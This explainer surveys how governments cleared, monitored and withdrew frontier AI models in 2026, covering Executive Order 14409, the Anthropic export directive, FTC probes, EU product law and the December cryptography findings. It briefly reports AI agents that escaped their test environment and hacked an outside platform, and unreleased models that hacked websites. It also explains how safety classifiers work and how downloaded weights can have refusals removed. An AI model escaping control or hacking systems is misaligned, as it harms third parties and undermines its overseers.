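# Government clearance, monitoring and withdrawal of frontier AI models

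## What does it mean to clear, monitor or withdraw an AI model?

Clearance, monitoring and withdrawal are ways for a government to control whether people can use the most capable AI models, before and after those models go on sale. Companies can release most other software when they like, and the authorities get involved only if it does harm.

AI companies also chose their own release dates until 2026. In April, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) why it would not offer the model to the public. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a voluntary government review of such models before release. Ten days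 later, Fortune (2026) reported, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, and Anthropic switched both off. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then delayed its next model's release to the general public by two weeks at the government's request.

### Frontier models and their weights

All of these are general-purpose models, meaning that a single model can write text, program and operate a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls this a moving benchmark. A model can drop out of the category without changing, because a competitor has released something better. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European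 Union's general law on AI, also defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models. The American executive order uses a narrower category, the covered frontier model, for models that pass a classified threshold of ability in cyber operations.

A frontier AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strength of each connection until the network gives good answers, and the numbers that record those strengths are called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are computer files that cost little to copy, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model.

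Developers can keep those files private or publish them. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Some hosted models work only inside an app. Others accept requests from a customer's own programs, and a few developers let customers train the model further on their own examples without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call such models open source, though the developers usually don't publish the training data or training code.

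Hosting matters for control because many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks are separate from its weights. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Automatic classifiers check each answer for signs of misuse as the model writes it, and in higher-risk cases they can pause the model while a larger one reviews the conversation. Suspicious activity can also lead OpenAI to review other conversations on the same account. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer avoids such classifiers and account reviews, and can remove the trained refusals with some further training.

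### The life of a model

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models that OpenAI released together in the summer of 2026, went through most of the usual stages in public view. The first stage was training, which starts with pre-training, the longest part. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-5.6 Sol* says the model's training data end on February 16, 2026, its "knowledge cutoff". Some of the training must therefore have happened after that date, in the four months or so before the first release. A government can step in this early by requiring reports on large training runs. Under the White House order, developers may also ask officials whether a model still in development counts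 as a covered frontier model.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use the model. Anthropic reports that its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before releasing a model internally. The review was voluntary and was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that outsiders generally know little about this stage, and a law that applies only once a product is sold can miss it. For example, the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

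The next stage is the limited preview, in which a few trusted partners may use the model before the public can. GPT-5.6 reached this stage on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A government can ask to examine the model before the partners receive it. The American order allows up to 30 days for this. A government can also have a say in who the partners are.

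General release of GPT-5.6 followed on July 9, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). After a general release, the developer of a hosted model can still change it, tighten its safeguards or turn it off, but nobody fully controls what happens to an open-weight model. Some models, such as Mythos Preview, never reach general release. Anthropic made it available only to partners and marked it as deprecated on June 9, which means it still works but the company advises customers to move to another model.

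A model's commercial life ends when it is retired. Requests to a Claude model begin to fail on the day Anthropic retires it, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and the model stopped working on November 30. Google and Amazon run some Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term, so a government worried about theft still has reason to worry after customers lose access.

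### Clearance, monitoring, withdrawal and recall

Clearance is a government decision, or an equivalent in practice, that must come before a developer releases a model. The equivalent can arise when a developer waits for approval that no law requires. GPT-5.6 is a borderline case. Axios wrote that the government had approved the companies in the preview, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. The preview had clearance in practice if OpenAI could not have gone ahead over a government objection. Otherwise, OpenAI had only kept officials informed.

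Post-release monitoring means watching how a released model behaves and what people do with it, and reporting incidents to the authorities. The EU AI Act uses a related term, "post-market monitoring system", for the provider's own work of collecting experience from use to find anything that needs correcting. In both cases the developer does most of the monitoring. The developer of a hosted model can do this because every request passes through servers that it or a partner runs. Once copies of an open-weight model spread and people modify them, nobody can observe their use to the same extent, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats limited traceability as a constraint on any monitoring after release.

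The terms withdrawal and recall come from product law. Taking a faulty kettle off shop shelves is a withdrawal, and getting it back from customers is a recall. The EU AI Act keeps this distinction for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. Under the Act, withdrawal is any measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall is any measure to get a system back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable it. For models, withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means disabling or taking back the copies that users hold.

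For a hosted model, the two have the same effect. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as the British broadcaster LBC reported. No customer had a copy to return, so revoking access stopped both new and existing customers from using the models. A provider can restore access the same way, and Anthropic now lists both models as active.

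The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can take down the model's download page, and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But downloaded copies keep working, and their owners can upload them again elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem either, since no one has to install it. Developers therefore have to make safety decisions before release, and some of them before training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers estimate in advance how much more dangerous a model will be once someone removes its safeguards, a gap that grows with the size of the model.

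A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. The developer can still switch off its own service, but the thief's copy will keep running. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Degrees of compulsion

Governments can pursue any of these aims with more or less force. The degrees differ mainly in what happens to a developer that refuses.

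| Degree | What the government does | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Requires a report about a model or a training run | A penalty for silence; the release itself can go ahead |
| Voluntary testing | Offers to examine the model before release | Formally, nothing |
| Request backed by pressure | Asks for a delay or a restricted release while holding stronger powers in reserve | Lost goodwill or contracts, or use of the stronger powers |
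| Licence requirement | Forbids a release or an export until it grants permission | Penalties for going ahead without permission |
| Order | Tells a developer to do or stop a particular thing | Penalties for disobeying |

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest American models to notify the government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Voluntary testing also began before the events of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a Commerce Department agency access to major new models before and after release. It also identifies the weakness of voluntary testing as the developer's ability to decline.

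On paper, the 2026 executive order belongs at the level of voluntary testing, and one clause states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Observers disagree about whether the government has gone a step further in practice. Soon after the signing, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the early-access review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that they have. In its view, the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI, which agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later, had certainly noticed.

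The timing is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's own explanation is better evidence. The company objected to the arrangement as a long-term default but said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". A developer that expected no consequences for refusing could have released the model sooner.

A licence requirement aimed at one company can look much like an order, but the two work differently. Under a licence requirement, the company can't proceed until an official approves, so the government can block it simply by delaying. Under an order, everything is allowed except what the order forbids, so officials have to act before anything is blocked. Both can affect people they don't cover. The June directive concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg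 Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

### Controlled security assets

The stronger measures rest on the idea that a frontier model is a controlled security asset, meaning something whose possession, transfer or use the state restricts because it affects national security. How well such restrictions work depends a good deal on what is being restricted.

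Enriched uranium is well suited to clearance, monitoring and withdrawal. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and weapons typically about 90. Enrichment takes large, conspicuous plants. American companies need a licence even to possess the material, and in most countries international inspectors check the stocks. Because uranium is a physical substance, removing some from a store leaves less behind, and careful bookkeeping can reveal the loss.

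Strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, was a much worse fit. The software was small, many people knew how to write it, and every copy worked as well as the original. Until 1996 the United States classed most such software as a munition and required a licence to export it, although Americans could write and use it freely. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an email encryption program called PGP, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the matter. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls.

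A frontier model is like uranium in that few organisations can produce it. Training takes scarce chips and a great deal of money, so officials can know who is able to do it. Once trained, the model is more like encryption, because its weights can be copied like any other file and a thief leaves the original in place. Unlike with uranium or encryption, a company can host a model and sell its use to millions of people without transferring it to any of them. A state can therefore restrict use and possession separately. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to a milder class of goods, the sensors, lasers and avionics that have both civilian and military uses. Governments coordinate their export controls on these goods under an agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

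If a government treats weights as a security asset, it has to consider how companies protect them as well as whom they sell to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told American defence and intelligence agencies to help industry secure these data centres. Such controls can also cover a developer's employees, as the Commerce Department's June directive did when it applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

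## How is other software regulated, and why treat frontier models differently?

Most software comes under post-market regulation, in which authorities enforce the rules after a product goes on sale, through investigations, corrections, recalls, fines and lawsuits. Hardly any software is a controlled security asset. Post-market regulation suits software fairly well because developers release far more programs and updates than any agency could inspect, and they can usually fix a fault with another update.

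Most software can be released without a government review, but some medical software and some encryption products need one first. These are the closest precedents for reviewing AI models before release.

### Consumer protection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law across most industries, including software. The FTC (2025) describes its two main tests. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

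The FTC has to prove its case. A company that contests the charges gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, and it can appeal to the full commission and then to a federal appeals court. An order usually becomes binding after 60 days, and each later violation can bring a civil penalty. The FTC can also ask a federal court to stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it can block a practice before it hurts anyone if it convinces a judge.

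Some FTC orders have covered AI models themselves. In 2021 the agency settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company had turned on facial recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

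Deletion is the closest thing in consumer law to recalling a model. But Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it got the data, and nobody claimed the models were dangerous in themselves. Deletion also works only if the company holds every copy.

The FTC is investigating frontier developers. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026, and the public learned of it on September 30. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that this was a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which most news reports call subpoenas. These can require a company to produce documents, testify or answer written questions, but the FTC needs a court order to enforce them if the company refuses.

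*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each of the FTC's demands for documents ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

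It is unclear how consumer law applies to the incidents behind the inquiry. In several of them, unreleased models hacked websites whose owners had never bought anything from the developer. The unfairness test concerns injury to consumers, so it may fit these victims poorly. Deception would be easier to argue if a company had told its customers its safeguards worked better than they did, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials.

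### Recalls by software update

Car makers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. More and more of these recalls are carried out by remote software update instead of at a garage.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). NHTSA had concluded that the controls on Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises, didn't do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed but issued the recall to end the investigation. The remedy, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, was a free over-the-air update that added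 controls and alerts to keep drivers attentive.

By the end of July 2024, Tesla had updated 94.4 percent of the cars. A year later the total was 2,002,587, or 98.6 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). Few recalls of physical parts come close to that rate, but more than 28,000 cars still lacked the update after 19 months. These figures count installations and don't measure whether the update made driving safer. NHTSA opened a second investigation into that question in April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars.

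The case is a good guide to correcting a hosted AI model, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. It is less helpful for open-weight models, because developers can't change copies that users have already downloaded.

### New European rules

The European Union has recently extended product law to software, including through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. From December 11, 2027, when the Act's main duties start, manufacturers will have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most will assess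 their own products, but makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products will need an outside assessor. National authorities will be able to order a withdrawal or recall, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act mostly excludes software that companies sell only as an online service. It covers remote processing only if a product needs it to work. A phone app that relies on its maker's hosted model could therefore be covered, while the same model might not be if customers reach it only through their own programs.

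The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software such as AI systems, that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a business's lost income, which is a large part of the damage from most cyberattacks. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer of a new frontier model might well be able to use that defence.

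### Lawsuits to stop AI development

Several plaintiffs in the United States are using post-market law to try to stop models from being built. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a court order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

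Their main tool is California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to seek an order against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- building AI systems that improve themselves
- developing AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
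- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own words and records. It describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment in July and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

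Such statements are good evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that any particular practice breaks the law. The plaintiffs must also show that they are entitled to sue, because private parties can sue under this statute only if they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice it objects to, so the plaintiffs may meet this requirement.

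State governments have made similar requests. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued the company, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. By mid-November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit or on Florida's request. If a judge granted such an order, the court would have to decide when a model was safe enough to proceed, without technical staff of its own.

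### Software that needs review first

Some medical software needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold. How much the maker has to prove depends on the product's risk. Many low-risk programs need no review. The maker of a moderate-risk product usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, though there is a separate route for products with no equivalent. The highest-risk products need evidence, usually from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective.

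In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In its maker's test of 900 patients at 10 clinics, the program correctly identified 87.4 percent of the people with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it. The agency could judge those results because the program had one stated purpose and doctors already had a way to check its answers. A frontier model has no single purpose, so officials would first have to decide which of its possible uses to examine, even if adequate tests existed.

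Prior review is difficult for software that changes often, because each update might need a new application. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing what the FDA calls predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, but anything outside the plan may need a new application. A similar arrangement could work for hosted AI models, whose developers adjust safeguards often. A plan for a new model would be harder to write, because developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do.

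Encryption products go through a lighter review, and only if a company wants to export them. For many ordinary products, the exporter decides which category applies and sends the Commerce Department a yearly report. For more sensitive ones, such as certain chips, programming libraries and network equipment, the exporter must file a classification request, which the National Security Agency (NSA) can also examine. The exporter can generally start shipping to most customers thirty days after filing, even if officials haven't replied. Stricter rules apply to some products and to foreign government buyers, and exports to embargoed countries aren't allowed. In 2000, after a court challenge, the government exempted most published source code from the licence requirement.

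The 30-day deadline matters a good deal, because a company that needs a licence has no such protection against delay.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must show what | When | Published standard | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consumer protection | The FTC must show an unfair or deceptive practice | Usually after release | Yes | Orders, including deletion of models; court injunctions | Full commission, then federal courts |
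| US vehicle recalls | The maker certifies its own vehicles; NHTSA must show a defect if the maker disputes it | After sale | Yes | Free repair, sometimes by software update | Federal courts |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker must show that its product meets security requirements | Before sale, from December 2027 | Yes | Correction, withdrawal, recall, fines | National courts |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person must show defect, damage and cause, with help from presumptions | After harm | Yes, though a general one | Compensation | National courts |
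| FDA software review | The maker must show safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing product | Before sale | Yes | Refusal; recall of products already sold | FDA supervisors, then federal courts |
| Encryption export review | The exporter must describe the product so that officials can classify it | Before export | Yes | Licence requirement; penalties | Commerce Department; narrow court review |
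| AI review under Executive Order 14409 | No formal burden; officials test the model | Before trusted partners get it | No; the threshold is classified | None in the order; officials can ask for a delay | No binding decision to appeal |
| June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department asserted a security risk; Anthropic then needed permission | Three days after Fable 5's launch | No published test for when a model's flaws justify a cut-off | Suspension of foreign nationals' access | Commerce Department; narrow court review |

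The timing of the AI review isn't unusual, since the FDA and the encryption office also act before a product reaches its buyers. The two AI measures differ because they lack a public standard. A medical software company can read the rules, run its tests and argue that it has passed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, makes a similar comparison with the EU, whose AI Office can evaluate models under powers set out in a published law.

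The security reason for secrecy is that a public threshold for dangerous cyber capability could show attackers what to look for, and might help a developer build a model that falls just below it. That may justify hiding the test questions, but it is a weaker reason to hide the procedure, such as who decides, how long they have and what a company can do if it disagrees.

### Severe harm

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules set in advance work better than lawsuits after an accident if regulators understand the risk better than companies do, if the damage could exceed what a company can pay, or if victims are unlikely to sue. The usual argument for treating frontier models differently is similar. It holds that the harm could be severe, that it could be irreversible, that developers have reasons to release too early, and that governments know things about threats that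 developers don't.

Other software can also cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, but no government responded by requiring prior approval for security updates. That was a single accident with a known fix, whereas the worry about frontier models is that they could help many people carry out deliberate attacks, including people who lack the skill today. Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws makes this worry credible for cyberattacks.

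Critics answer that governments should look at the added risk, meaning what attackers can do with the model that they couldn't do without it. If a rival model offers the same help, blocking one release achieves little. RUSI observes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed sharply, and that some open models are approaching the frontier on tests of cyber skill. An attacker's own tools and expertise also matter a great deal. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model that anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

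The strength of the objection depends on how far behind the rivals are. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a review can hardly reduce the danger. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a one-month delay gives defenders some time to repair the most important systems. RUSI reports that closed models still lead at the most demanding kinds of exploitation, so they still add some risk. The objection is therefore stronger against long or open-ended restrictions than against short ones.

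### Irreversible harm

Switching off a hosted model doesn't recover stolen data or undo an attack on a hospital, and published weights can't be recalled. Fines and compensation look inadequate for the worst cases mainly because the harm can't be reversed. Officials can end a delay at any time, so it seems sensible to wait when they are unsure.

But waiting can also do permanent damage. A model that finds security flaws helps people repair them, and each month without it leaves some flaws open to attackers who find them by other means. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer,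 2026). Some signatories sell such defensive tools, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their motives.

Giving trusted partners access first is meant to provide the benefit without the danger. It works best for large companies that maintain widely used software, since their fixes protect everyone who installs them. Small hospitals, water utilities and volunteer programmers are less likely to get early access, and they often have the weakest defences.

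### Incentives to release early

A developer collects the revenue from a new model, but other people may bear much of the harm. A company that delays a release can also lose customers to a competitor. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how they were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. The threat of lawsuits corrects such incentives only up to the amount a company and its insurers can pay. If Anthropic's warning about insurance is right, that amount is well below the worst-case damages.

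The companies don't always rush, though. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public before any government review existed, and OpenAI said in September that it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Reputation and fear of liability evidently influence their release decisions. It is harder to know whether they still would if a competitor released a similar model without limits.

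Another objection is that review protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers can pay for lawyers and security staff and absorb a month's delay more easily than new ones can. The White House finished its framework for reviewing models on August 1 but didn't publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

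A high threshold would weaken this objection, since only companies already spending hundreds of millions of dollars would need a review. But a small developer can't tell whether a classified threshold applies to its next model, and it can't prepare for a procedure that only its larger competitors have read. Publishing the framework would remove much of the unfairness without weakening the review.

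### What governments know

Intelligence agencies track hostile states and criminal groups, and know about weaknesses in important systems that the owners keep secret. A developer can test whether its model writes working attack code, but it may not know that a foreign agency is looking for that kind of code. In June 2026 the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about attacks using frontier AI, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

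Outsiders can't check secret knowledge, so a government can use it as cover for other aims. Loesel (2026) made this argument in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, before the executive order came out. A developer earns nothing from a model while officials hold it back, so officials can extract concessions. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a registration scheme for algorithms and AI services became a licensing system because regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. He recommends voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

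China's experience shows that a registry can turn into censorship, though American courts would resist this more than Chinese courts would. Officials can also apply political pressure through ordinary regulation. Curi noted that the FTC's focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC's chair also co-leads President Trump's task force on advanced AI. But the FTC has to go to court to enforce its demands, and the company can keep selling its models in the meantime. A licence requirement is easier to abuse, and the abuse is harder to prove, because officials can keep a model off the market just by delaying a decision.

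### The securitisation critique

RUSI's commentary raises a more general worry about securitisation. Security scholars use this term for the process by which people come to treat an issue as an existential threat, so urgent that a small group may take exceptional measures without the usual debate or disclosure. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention and that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access. But it objects that a few officials and companies now decide who may use these models, on criteria that nobody else can see.

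It expects three bad results. The first is fragmentation, where each company and government sets its own levels of access and independent testers can't be sure of getting what they need. The second is exclusion, because people outside the United States can lose a model overnight. The third is capture. Each developer negotiates separately with Washington, so the government can shape what developers sell, and a company it favours can gain contracts and an advantage over rivals.

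The evidence is strongest for exclusion, since the June directive cut off allied customers along with everyone else. RUSI also argues that such measures will push other countries towards their own models or Chinese open-weight ones. That is plausible, but some of its examples predate the directive. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. Capture is mostly a prediction so far, though OpenAI's reluctant agreement to restrict GPT-5.6 is the sort of bargain RUSI has in mind.

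RUSI would keep the security review but subject it to published criteria and established security principles, such as giving each person only the access a task requires and setting an end date. It asks, for instance, whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". RUSI admits that standards bodies work slowly, so it suggests agreeing on basic disclosure rules first and formal standards later.

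### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent discovery tests all these arguments in practice. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop cryptographic attacks.

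Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published two improved attacks found with Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and public attacks help show which of the new methods deserve trust.

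The December weaknesses concern cryptography that people use now, which makes the argument about irreversible harm much stronger. Nobody can take back a published attack, and if the flaws affect encryption, an attacker could also decode messages recorded years ago. Outsiders can't tell how severe the danger is, and a government that knows more may still explain it badly. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a statement the same day from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting statements unsettled financial markets.

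The case favours the companies on incentives, because both reported what they had found and kept the methods to themselves even though no release depended on government approval. Knowledge also passed from the developers to the state, while the argument about special knowledge depends on it passing the other way. Officials could still contribute what the companies lacked, an idea of which government systems were exposed and which adversaries might already know about the flaws. But officials also have a conflict of interest, since intelligence agencies break encryption as part of their work and may prefer that some flaws stay secret. In this case, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to safer methods.

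The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so withdrawing a model wouldn't remove them. Another laboratory could find the same flaws, and the two companies pointed out that American labs aren't the only ones doing this research. Secrecy therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. Here they can do a lot without knowing the details, by moving their systems to the government's post-quantum standards, which are public and unaffected by the new findings. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Defenders can't do this for most software flaws, because a programmer has to know where a fault is to repair it.

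The episode therefore supports a duty to report dangerous findings more strongly than it supports a general power over releases. The models involved hadn't been released, so a review triggered by release would have come too late to catch the discovery. Security researchers already have a routine for reporting such findings, called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first part of that routine but have given no date for publication.

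## How does the United States review models before release?

No federal statute requires a developer to show the government a new model before releasing it. Reviews instead rely on voluntary testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 and mostly private talks between officials and companies. The written rules are short and describe a voluntary process. How the process works in practice is less clear, because officials handled the most important case before finishing the rules and then kept the rules secret.

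### Testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agreements let the AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up under President Biden, test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, and observers expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

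On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

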